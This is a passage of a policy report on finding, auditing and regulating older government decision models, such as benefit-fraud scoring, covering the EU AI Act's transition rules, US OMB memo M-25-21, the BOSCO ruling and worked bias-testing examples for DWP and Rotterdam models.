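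The same method would only partly document a learned model. The code may show how the model combines its inputs, but the reason for each weight lies in the training data. A model that read its inputs from ISIS would also have learned from the wrong superannuation figures, and its code would not have shown this.

### When the code, data or staff are gone

If the source code is lost but the program still runs, engineers can give it invented cases and see how it scores them. They should do this in a copy of the system, where a test claim can't trigger a payment or a letter.

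Suppose the lost model is a logistic regression like the French one. A test household scores 10 per cent. The engineer adds more than €250 a month of in-work benefit, changes nothing else, and the score rises to 23 per cent. The odds have gone from 10:90 to 23:77, so the benefit multiplies them by about 2.7. For a model like this with 30 yes-or-no inputs, 31 test cases (one baseline and one for each input) are enough to recover every multiplier.

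The engineer should then change two inputs together. If the odds rise by the product of the two multipliers, those two inputs act independently. If not, the effect of each depends on the other, and 31 cases are too few. Thirty yes-or-no inputs can combine in more than a billion ways, so nobody can test a complicated model completely. Testing is also much slower if the system shows only whether it flagged the case, not the score.

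Analysts can also reconstruct a model from logs. If the agency kept past inputs and scores, they can fit a new model that imitates the old one. They need the inputs as they were at the time, because the system of record may since have overwritten details such as a claimant's address and income. Agreement on the flagged claims is a better test of the copy than overall agreement. If the old model flagged 50 claims in 1,000, a useless copy that flagged none would still agree with it 95 per cent of the time.

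Neither method shows whether the model's predictions were right, because checking that requires the outcomes of real cases. If neither method is possible, for instance because a supplier hosts the model, refuses test access and has kept no logs, the agency should declare the model unauditable and set a date to stop using it. This step is drastic because the model may work well, but the agency cannot show that it does.

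### What suppliers and auditors can see

Asking the supplier about a model often produces little information. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form that US state and local governments use to question companies selling them AI. The form has 23 open-ended questions on matters such as training data, testing and intended use. The researchers analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

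Governments wanted the forms that suppliers filled out to help them judge risk, but suppliers often treated them as marketing or a low-stakes chore. The answers often lacked the design and testing details an agency would need to make a decision. Suppliers worried about legal risk and about competitors, since many completed forms are public. The coalition of governments behind the form mainly checked whether suppliers had answered every question, not whether the answers were accurate.

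Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation, but they may be less useful for this when the model is already embedded. A company bidding for a contract has a reason to answer follow-up questions, but one that sold a model ten years ago may have none until the contract comes up for renewal. The interviewees from suppliers all worked for firms with at most 200 employees, so the study provides less evidence about large companies such as Microsoft, the most common outside supplier in Canada's register.

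Poor access to data can also make an audit unreliable. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The simulated auditor had the simple task of comparing how the model treated different groups, using either summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. They found that common privacy protections, such as removing or altering parts of the data, could make results from individual records much less reliable.

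A small sample alone can hide a real difference. Suppose a model flags 10 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of another, and the agency releases 200 records from each. The margin of error on the five-point gap is about 6.5 points either way, so the auditor can't rule out equal treatment. With 5,000 records from each group, the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points and the gap is clear.

Zaccour and colleagues argue that the data an auditor gets should depend on what the audit needs, whereas at present the audited organisation usually decides. They warn that an organisation can hand over poor data and still claim to be transparent. Summary tables are safer to share, and adding a little random noise to them protects privacy well, but an auditor who receives only tables has to trust that the agency counted correctly.

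### BOSCO and the case for secrecy

Spain's Supreme Court has addressed some of the usual arguments for keeping government software secret, in a case about BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills for poorer and vulnerable households. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and the program returns a green or red result, usually without reasons for a refusal. Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, believed that the program was wrongly refusing some widows and asked for the source code to compare it with the law.

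Civio complained to Spain's transparency council in November 2018. The council granted access to the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two courts later sided with the government. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) calls the government's appeal to intellectual property an excuse. In September 2025, the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025).

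The government argued that it owned the copyright. The court agreed, but thought this mattered less for a program the state had created to carry out a public duty, because copyright mainly exists to reward creators and help them recover their costs. The court added that the government could protect its interests by forbidding Civio to share the code or use it for other purposes.

The security argument was more serious. Government experts warned that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach applicants' data, including records of disability and gender-based violence. The Tribunal Supremo accepted that publishing code makes weaknesses more dangerous. But this is true of any program, so if that risk were enough on its own, all government code would have to stay secret. The code contained no personal data, and outside reviewers might find weaknesses that the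 government could then fix. The court also noted that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

These replies seem right for BOSCO, but they leave some risk. An old system may have weaknesses that its owner can't fix quickly, and an attacker needs to find only one. The agency could let reviewers read the code on its own premises, or fix the worst problems before releasing the code. Either would be better than refusing access indefinitely.

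Agencies that run fraud models also worry that dishonest claimants could game the models if they knew what raises their score. There is little to game in BOSCO, because the conditions for the discount are already public law. The worry is more reasonable for a model that looks for suspicious behaviour, because a fraudster who learns that repeated downward corrections of income raise the score can stop making them.

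Even so, Caf has published the weights of its model, including the weight for those corrections, and has kept using the model. Many inputs, such as having a student child, are hard to fake and pointless for an honest family to hide. An agency can also keep some checks random, so that no claimant can be sure of avoiding one. If it still worries that claimants will game the model, it can show the weights to an auditor in confidence and publish the model's purpose, data sources and error rates.

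The BOSCO ruling may not cover every embedded model. The Tribunal Supremo relied partly on the program making the decision itself, so an agency whose model only flags people for a caseworker could argue that its case is different. The source code of a learned model may also be just a few lines that multiply each input by a weight stored in another file. Someone who wins access only to the code would then learn almost nothing about who gets flagged, so a request should also name the weights, the threshold and the definitions of the inputs.

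## Which rules reach systems already in service

Once an agency knows what a model does, its lawyers can work out which rules apply to it. Recent AI laws mostly start with new systems, and give old ones extra time or exempt them. Data protection and equality laws usually cover old systems too, because they apply to what an agency does to people today.

### Duties that already applied

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, has no general exemption for older software. It requires agencies to have a legal basis for using personal data and to assess the risks of the most intrusive uses, and it limits the decisions a computer can make alone. The Dutch benefits model and the tax administration's fraud list both dated from 2013, and the data protection authority fined the finance minister over each.

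European police forces come under a separate data protection law, Directive 2016/680, which does make an allowance for old systems. Forces must log who consults or changes personal data, but member states could excuse systems set up before 6 May 2016 from logging until May 2023 if compliance would take disproportionate effort. In exceptional cases they could extend this to May 2026, ten years after the directive came into force.

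British public bodies also have a duty to consider how their work affects people of different races, sexes and ages. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its live facial recognition software, in use since 2017, was biased. The supplier had refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal its training data. The court thought the refusal understandable but held that it did not excuse the force.

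An agency with an old model can already be breaking the law, even if no AI statute covers the model yet. The older laws forbid discrimination but, unlike the newer rules, don't list the tests an agency should run on a model or the records it should keep.

### The EU's deadline for old systems

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include models that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for benefits, and several kinds used by police. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it into service, must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document it, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties, and an agency that uses a model it built itself is both provider and deployer.

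These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

Article 111 of the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already in service when the duties start, until someone significantly changes their design. But if a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030, even if its design has not changed.

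AI components of the EU's large border and justice databases, which hold records such as visas, asylum seekers' fingerprints and criminal convictions, have until 31 December 2030 to comply with the AI Act. This deadline applies to components in service before 2 August 2027, according to *Article 111* in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial consolidated text. The 2026 amendment did not change that cutoff, so a high-risk component that enters service between August and December 2027 seems to fall under the earlier deadline for public authorities. Lawmakers probably moved one date and forgot to move the other.

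None of these grace periods covers practices that the Act bans, such as some forms of social scoring. Most of the bans have applied to both old and new systems since 2 February 2025.

The amendment also changed which systems count as old. A model that an agency first puts into service in the autumn of 2027 now gets the same treatment as one from 2009. A system's age depends on when the first unit of its "type and model" came into service. If a supplier sold a fraud-scoring product to one agency in 2026, a second agency could install the same unchanged product in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. Lawmakers moved the start date but not the 2030 deadline, so the gap between the two shrank from four years to two years and eight months.

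### A benefits model from 2019

If a benefits agency built a model in 2019 to score claims, and the model counts as high-risk, the date the full duties apply depends on what the agency does with the model.

| What the agency does | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Leaves the model alone | 2 August 2030 |
| Rebuilds it in November 2027 | 2 August 2030, because the rebuild comes before the start date |
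| Rebuilds it in March 2028 | March 2028 |
| Leaves it alone and retires it in July 2030 | Never |

If the agency rebuilds the model in March 2028, it has to comply 29 months earlier than if it does nothing. The rule therefore gives agencies a reason to leave old models alone, though a public body can delay compliance by at most 32 months this way. The delay is most useful to an agency that plans to scrap its model before the deadline, since it avoids the work altogether. An agency that plans to keep its model has to do the work by 2030 anyway, and may well find it cheaper to do during a rebuild, while the people who understand the model are still on the project.

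Smaller repairs are harder to judge. According to the European Commission's *Recital 177*, an explanatory passage of the Act, a "significant change" means much the same as a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A model from 2019 never had a conformity assessment, so it has no list of planned changes to consult.

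Suppose the agency discovers in 2028 that its model gives foreign applicants higher scores, as the Dutch one did. Analysts would have to retrain the model to remove the nationality indicator, and a cautious lawyer might worry that retraining brings all the new duties forward. Data protection and equality law already require the repair, so that worry would not justify a delay. But if a fault only wastes caseworkers' time, no other law requires the agency to fix it, and the agency might wait until 2030. Regulators could reduce this risk by stating that a correction is not a significant change if it lowers the error rate and leaves the model's purpose the same.

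### The case for giving agencies time

The official reasons for a transition period are legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity of service. These reasons have some merit, because an agency can't document a model it hasn't found, and rebuilding lost records takes years, as Services Australia's struggle with its pension rules showed. If every duty had applied at once, many agencies would have had to choose between breaking the law and switching off systems that people depend on.

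This argument is much stronger for some systems than for others. If an agency switches off the program that calculates pensions, pensioners don't get paid. But if it switches off a model that picks which claims to check, caseworkers can pick them at random or by simple rules for a while. They will find fewer overpayments per check, but every claimant will still get paid. Article 111 gives both kinds of system the same deadline.

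It also sets no intermediate deadlines. It could reasonably have required agencies to list their high-risk models by 2028 and name an owner for each by 2029, since neither task depends on technical standards. Instead, agencies may leave all the work to the last months.

The 2026 amendment gives some help to agencies that want to start early. Checking whether a model treats ethnic groups differently usually requires data on ethnicity, which has special protection under data protection law. The amendment lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough, if they restrict access to it and delete it afterwards.

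### One year in the United States

American agencies had less time. In April 2025, the director of the White House budget office (OMB) issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). This memorandum, known as M-25-21, gave agencies 365 days to apply minimum practices to new and existing "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services.

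For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the AI before deployment
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- offer human review and appeal where appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public

The impact assessment must include comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the AI, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. If the agency can't see the code or the data, it must test the system from outside, for instance by sending it queries and observing the results. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers procurement.

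The requirements suit old systems in two ways. They cover even simple models, such as a logistic regression from 2012, and they apply to the AI function rather than the whole IT system around it, so an agency can stop a fraud model and keep paying benefits. But the definition excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so it would not cover a scheme like Robodebt.

If a high-impact use did not meet the practices by 3 April 2026, the agency had to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The main exception is a waiver, which an agency's chief AI officer can grant by explaining in writing why a practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Limited pilots are also exempt, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems. It creates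 no rights for the public, so enforcement depends on OMB and the agencies.

This was the second such deadline. An earlier Biden administration memorandum had told agencies to adopt similar practices or stop using non-compliant AI from December 2024, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Agencies therefore had about two years' notice.

### What agencies had done by April 2026

The technology news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline. Its *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is the best public account of the results, though it relies on what agencies published or told reporters.

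The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most to report, filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also moved four other uses from deployed to retired or pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not comply, and NASA said it had removed such uses. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, although its new inventory listed a high-impact pilot as retired.

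Other entries were incomplete. NASA's single high-impact use still had no independent review, and its monitoring procedures were unfinished. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The General Services Administration reported that it had not needed to end any use for non-compliance, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk, so outsiders could not verify the claim.

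Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, which had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool did not need a waiver, because the department had classed it as not high-impact.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. Justice and Homeland Security matter most for policing. Several Justice Department components had not completed the required assessments and described the work as in progress, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search government records for matching faces. A partial government shutdown had restricted that department's work for more than 50 days when FedScoop published its account.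 Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse, since agencies had known the date for a year.

The memorandum led agencies to fill in forms they had left blank and withdraw a few tools. It is harder to know whether the remaining tools became safer, because a completed field shows only that someone recorded a test, and outsiders can rarely judge from the public inventories whether the test was any good.

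### Relabelling as a way out

An agency can also avoid the duties by deciding that a use is not high-impact. M-25-21 lists uses that officials should presume to be high-impact, including face matching by law enforcement, decisions on benefits and the detection of benefit fraud. An official can overturn the presumption with a written finding that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision.

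Homeland Security often decided that uses presumed to be high-impact were not. Its first inventory of 2026 listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to MeriTalk, another government technology news site. The department had therefore exempted 47 per cent of these 97 uses. In a later update it exempted a few more, including a tool travellers use to confirm their identity on their own phones. FedScoop reported that Customs and Border Protection gave no justification for that change. In October 2026, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that the department and its immigration enforcement agency had not met even the administration's minimal standards.

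Agencies don't always relabel a system to avoid the rules. Around the deadline, the Department of Energy reclassified two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a system for managing records. None of these seems to be the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and the original labels may have been overcautious. The number of relabelled uses is therefore a poor measure of how many agencies are avoiding the rules. Readers need the written reasons to judge a change, so a missing justification is more worrying than the change itself.

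In August 2026 the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) encouraged more exemptions. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) describes OPM's advice that most AI in federal hiring, including tools that help evaluate individual applicants, is not high-impact. OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work, the official's review is the real basis for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without formally deciding it.

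Anex-Ries's objection seems right for many embedded models. Suppose a model ranks 10,000 benefit claims and staff have time to check 500. A caseworker reviews each of the 500 and decides for herself whether payments should continue, so officials could argue that the score is not the basis for stopping anyone's payments. But the score is almost the only basis for checking those 500 people rather than the other 9,500, and a check can delay money someone needs for rent. Whether the model counts as high-impact then depends on whether the official chooses to write about the decision to check a claim or the decision to stop payments.

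However, OPM's test is stricter than it may look. The Dutch employees who checked high-scoring applications could not see which indicators had produced the score, so they could not have evaluated its logic. An agency that applied the test honestly would have to treat such a model as high-impact.

European agencies are less able to relabel systems this way. Under the AI Act, a provider may argue that a system on the high-risk list only does a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles individuals, as a model that scores claimants does. An agency could still argue that choosing claims for checks is not the same as evaluating eligibility. The Act's recitals also exclude models for tax authorities' administrative work from the high-risk category for law enforcement, so these duties may never apply to many models that select tax returns for audit.

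### Canada's cut-off and Britain's plan

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that help an official decide as well as those that decide alone, so a department can't avoid it by having an official sign off on the system's decisions, a loophole in the American rules. Departments must publish an impact assessment and take stronger precautions, such as outside review, as the likely impact rises.

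Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. Its 2025 revision gave existing systems until 24 June 2026 to meet the new requirements, but only if the directive already covered them. A model from 2014 can stay exempt indefinitely, whereas Europe sets a final date, so Canadian departments have a stronger incentive to leave such a model unchanged. The cut-off may partly explain why so few Canadian government tools have a published assessment, though some of the tools probably make no decisions about individuals, and some departments may not have complied.

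Britain has no equivalent law for police face searches yet. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the existing requirements as a "vast patchwork" and announced a plan for new legislation on 4 November 2026. The government intends to create an independent watchdog, require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and write a statutory code of practice. If a force refused to comply, the watchdog could in extreme cases ask a court to stop the force from using the technology.

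The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the formal response to a public consultation, extends the plan to other public bodies and similar technologies. The new watchdog would also take over the work of existing overseers. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition* points out that the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales has no statutory role in overseeing police use of images, a gap the new watchdog would fill. Since 2022, Scotland has had a statutory code that covers police images.

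The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, argues in *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) that data protection must remain central to governing the technologies covered by the consultation, including under any new framework. For now, data protection, equality and human rights law are the main protections available.

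On 17 November William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plan but listed what was still missing. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) asks which safeguards will be in the law and which in the code, who will judge whether a use works well enough, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. The government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. When it does, members will also have to decide how soon the testing requirement should apply to face-matching software that forces already use.

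## Testing a benefits fraud model for error and unequal treatment

Equality law can require an agency to find out whether its fraud model treats some groups worse than others, but it doesn't set out a method. An auditor first decides what question the audit should answer, then obtains scores and outcomes, measures accuracy, compares groups, and looks for the causes of any difference.

### Settling the question and getting the data

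An auditor can't test whether a model is biased without knowing which decision to examine, what counts as a hit and which groups to compare. With most fraud models, the decision is whom to check. A hit could be proven fraud or any overpayment, and that choice made a big difference in the French figures. The agency should write down all three choices before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it can usually find some measure on which the model looks fair.

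The auditor then needs a record for every claim the model scored, including those it did not flag. Each record should contain the score, the threshold in force when the claim was scored, the result of any check and the claimant's group. When the Department for Work and Pensions tested its Universal Credit advances model, it picked one request per claimant at random so that nobody who had applied several times would be counted more than once.

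The department counts a flag as correct if the employee who checked the case refused the payment, but some refusals may be due to a missing document rather than fraud. The auditor can estimate how often this happens by giving a sample of cases to a second employee who can't see the first decision.

### Accuracy, and the claims nobody checked

Suppose an agency has 10,000 claims, of which 300 are wrong. Its model flags 1,000 claims, and 150 of those are wrong. The model's precision is therefore 15 per cent, five times the 3 per cent expected from choosing claims at random. The model catches half of the wrong claims and sends 850 people with correct claims for a check.

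The share of wrong claims that a model catches equals its gain over chance multiplied by the share of claims it flags. Here that is 5 × 10 per cent, or 50 per cent. With the same gain, a model that flagged only 1 per cent of claims would catch 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If an agency publishes only the gain, the public cannot work out how much fraud or error the model misses.

In practice, the agency would know about only the 150 wrong claims it found. Nobody checked the other 9,000 claims, so the 150 wrong ones among them look correct in its files. This problem is called selective labels, meaning that the agency knows the outcomes only of cases it chose to check. Auditors cannot tell from the files which wrong claims the model missed, and any later model trained on them would have those claims labeled as correct.

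To estimate how many wrong claims the model misses, the agency has to check a random sample of the claims it did not flag. If caseworkers check 900 of the 9,000, they should find about 15 wrong ones, which would suggest that the model missed about 150. With so few wrong claims in the sample, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 90 to 250. The sample also nearly doubles the caseworkers' load and puts almost 900 more people with correct claims through a check. The agency can ease this burden by spreading the checks over a year and keeping them light.

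Agencies already check random samples of claims for other purposes. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) explains that the Department for Work and Pensions uses them to estimate fraud and error across its benefits, and that sampling covered 91 per cent of its benefit spending in 2025–26. Analysts could run a fraud model on the claims in such a sample and compare its scores with the results, without repeating the checks.

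Advances are an exception. The department has no formal programme of random checks on them, according to *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's most senior official to the parliamentary committee that oversees public spending. The department infers the level of fraud in advances from its wider statistics, and estimated it at between £0 and £60 million for 2024–25.

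### Comparing two groups

Now suppose that the 10,000 claims come from two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong claims | 240 (3%) | 60 (3%) |
| Claims the model flags | 600 (7.5%) | 400 (20%) |
| Correct flags | 110 | 40 |
| False positives | 490 | 360 |
| Precision | 18.3% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 6.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of wrong claims caught | 45.8% | 66.7% |

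The false positive rate is the share of people with correct claims whom the model flags. In group A that is 490 of 7,760 people, and in group B it is 360 of 1,940. Someone with a correct claim is therefore about three times as likely to face a check in group B as in group A, a difference that the overall precision of 15 per cent does not show.

Precision can be calculated from the flagged claims alone. An exact false positive rate also requires the random sample, but so few unflagged claims are wrong that treating them all as correct would barely change the rates, to 6.2 and 18.4 per cent for the two groups. The share of wrong claims caught cannot be estimated without the sample. If the 900 sampled claims mirrored the unflagged population, only 160 would come from group B, and about two of those would be wrong. The auditor should therefore sample group B more heavily and adjust for this when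 combining the groups.

Group B does worse on both precision and the false positive rate, but two groups can also have the same precision and different false positive rates. Suppose 3 per cent of employees' claims and 6 per cent of self-employed people's claims are wrong. The model checks 1,000 claims from each group, catches half of the wrong ones and has a precision of 20 per cent in both groups. It flags 75 employees, 60 of them wrongly, and 150 self-employed people, 120 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is 6.2 per cent for employees and 12.8 per cent for the self-employed. A flag is equally likely to be right in either group, but a self-employed person whose claim is correct is about twice as likely to be flagged as an employee whose claim is correct.

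This follows from a formula, in which *b* is the share of claims in a group that are wrong:

false positive rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of wrong claims caught

If two groups have the same precision and the same share caught but a different *b*, their false positive rates must differ. An agency then has to choose which measure matters more. The false positive rate matters more to honest claimants because it is their chance of being checked unnecessarily.

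However, groups A and B have the same share of wrong claims, so the formula allows a model to treat them equally on all three measures. If an agency explains a disparity as an unavoidable trade-off, the auditor should ask for evidence from random checks that the groups differ in their share of wrong claims.

### Tracing the cause

Unequal error rates often come from an input that is more common in one group. Suppose the model adds points for a recent change of address, and people in group B move more often. The auditor refits the model without that input. The number of people flagged in group B falls from 400 to 250, and the number flagged correctly falls from 40 to 37. Group A's results barely change. In group B, the input had led to 147 unnecessary checks and found only three additional wrong claims.

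Caseworkers' decisions may also be wrong, which is harder to detect. Suppose caseworkers are more suspicious of group B and wrongly record an error in 34 of its 360 flagged claims that were correct. The report would then show 74 correct flags out of 400 for group B, a precision of 18.5 per cent, and no gap with group A. Any model trained on those decisions would also reproduce the caseworkers' bias. A second, independent decision on a sample of cases can reveal the bias, particularly if someone first removes names and other signs of group membership.

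### When the agency doesn't know who belongs to which group

Many agencies hold no reliable data on ethnicity or disability. Universal Credit claimants can skip the equality questions, and the department analyses a characteristic only if at least 70 per cent of people answer. Too few of the people flagged by its advances model had answered, so age, which the department calculates from dates of birth, was the only legally protected characteristic it could test. An earlier National Audit Office report found that testing was also hindered because the department kept personal data separate on its analytical platforms for security reasons, according to UKAuthority, a public-sector technology news site.

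Amnesty International told Parliament that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The criticism fairly describes the current data, but the department has several ways to get better data.

The simplest way to collect demographic data for these tests is to survey a random sample of flagged and unflagged claimants and promise them that caseworkers will never see their answers. A few thousand good responses are more useful than a large file with many gaps, because staff can follow up the people who don't reply. Alternatively, a statistics office could link the model's results to a census or another survey and return only totals. The department also pays disability benefits, so its files should identify many disabled claimants, though not those who never applied for these benefits.

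If neither is possible, analysts can compare flag rates across neighbourhoods. Suppose group B makes up 60 per cent of claimants in some areas and 10 per cent in others. With the flag rates in the table, the model would flag 15 per cent of claimants in the first areas and 8.75 per cent in the second. This difference of 6.25 points understates the gap between the groups, because both kinds of area are mixed. Dividing it by the difference in group B's share of claimants (0.5) gives the actual gap, 12.5 points. The method works only if the model flags each group at the same rate wherever its members live, so it is better for detecting possible unequal treatment than for proving it.

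### Rotterdam's ranked list

Outsiders can sometimes do the tests an agency has not done. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how investigative journalists spent two years trying to obtain a government risk model, making more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities willing to share its code. It also handed over the list of inputs, its own evaluations and its data scientists' handbook. When it faced possible court action, it released the model itself.

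The city built the model with the consulting firm Accenture. Between 2017 and 2021, officials used it to rank all of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and they selected the top 1,000 for investigation each year on average. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and the length of a person's last relationship. A caseworker's note about signs of low self-esteem could move that person up the ranking.

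Because the journalists had the model, they could examine its design and inputs as well as its effect on different groups. They concluded that it discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood. Experts they consulted thought it performed little better than random selection, so the city gained almost nothing from burdening some groups more than others.

Rotterdam had evaluated its model's performance, but it told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that officials could have identified the biases before using the model by examining its categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. Inputs such as gender and language skills should prompt questions, but their absence is only weak evidence that a model treats people equally,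 as Amsterdam later found.

### Whom the British advances model flags

The Department for Work and Pensions has published a more systematic test of its model, covering requests between April 2024 and March 2025. It reports two ratios instead of rates. A referral ratio of 2 means that the model was twice as likely to refer someone in a group to an employee as someone in the comparison group. The second ratio compares how often referrals from the two groups were correct. The department calls a ratio notable if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

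| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

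The results for people aged 55 to 65 are the clearest sign of a fault. The model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but those referrals were little more than half as likely to be correct. The figure of 49 for the oldest group is less reliable, because that group made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. The department acknowledged that the model was working less well than expected for older claimants.

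Whether the model treats UK and non-UK nationals equally depends on the measure. Its precision, the share of referrals that were correct, was about the same for both groups. But non-UK applicants were more than twice as likely to be wrongly referred. For example, if the model referred 10 of every 1,000 UK nationals and was wrong about 8, it would refer about 23 of every 1,000 non-UK nationals and be wrong about 18. The finding of equal precision also assumes that the employees who refused payments were fair to both groups. Employees can't see the risk score, but they may well see an applicant's nationality.

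In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for EU citizens' rights, closed an inquiry into the model. Its report, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), says the IMA was assured, on the basis of classified evidence, that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor. This is compatible with a referral ratio of 2.27, since other inputs can be more common among foreign applicants. The department's explanation is that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so false requests can resemble honest ones from a particular group. That may be right, but honest people in the group still face the extra checks.

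The department judged the model's results for couples too favourably. Both ratios were below 1, which it took to mean that the model was tracking risk. But a couple's referral was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a single person's, a larger gap than for the oldest age groups apart from the over-65s. If more than about 21 per cent of single people's referrals were correct, couples were also more likely than single people to face a mistaken referral. Outsiders can't tell whether they were, because the department did not publish the underlying rates.

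Some of these disparities had been reported before. The National Audit Office's earlier report mentioned evidence of bias towards older claimants. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal assessment from February 2024 that found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The 2025 assessment no longer treated reported illness as a measure of disability, or being in a couple as a measure of marital status. This is more accurate in law, but it left both protected characteristics untested.

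### What the advances model gains

According to the assessment, the model's success rate was 2.9 times that of a control sample, which combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This phrase most likely means that the department drew the same fraction of each kind, because if half of the sample had been high-risk, the ratio could not have exceeded 2, even with no fraud among the low-risk requests. If so, the sample resembles all requests, and the model is almost three times as good as chance.

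The control sample also gives the department some information about fraud the model misses. Yet the department's most senior official could not give precise figures for advances fraud. The sample may be too small for a national estimate, or the checks on it may not be thorough enough.

The financial gain is small. According to Schofield, the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. That is at most about £700 per refusal. Trendall reports that the department did not answer when asked whether the savings had exceeded the model's cost.

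The usual harm from a mistaken referral is also small. The median delay for approved requests that the model had referred was one day, but some took longer, and a longer delay could be serious for someone with no money for food. The department concluded that it was reasonable to keep using the model, and promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It later sent Parliament an assessment of the model's effectiveness (DWP, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

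### A new test on existing Universal Credit claims

The department is now testing a model that could have a wider reach. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the model identifies existing claims for review. The department says that staff will make all decisions, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the reviews check whether people are receiving the right amount, and can reveal underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud.

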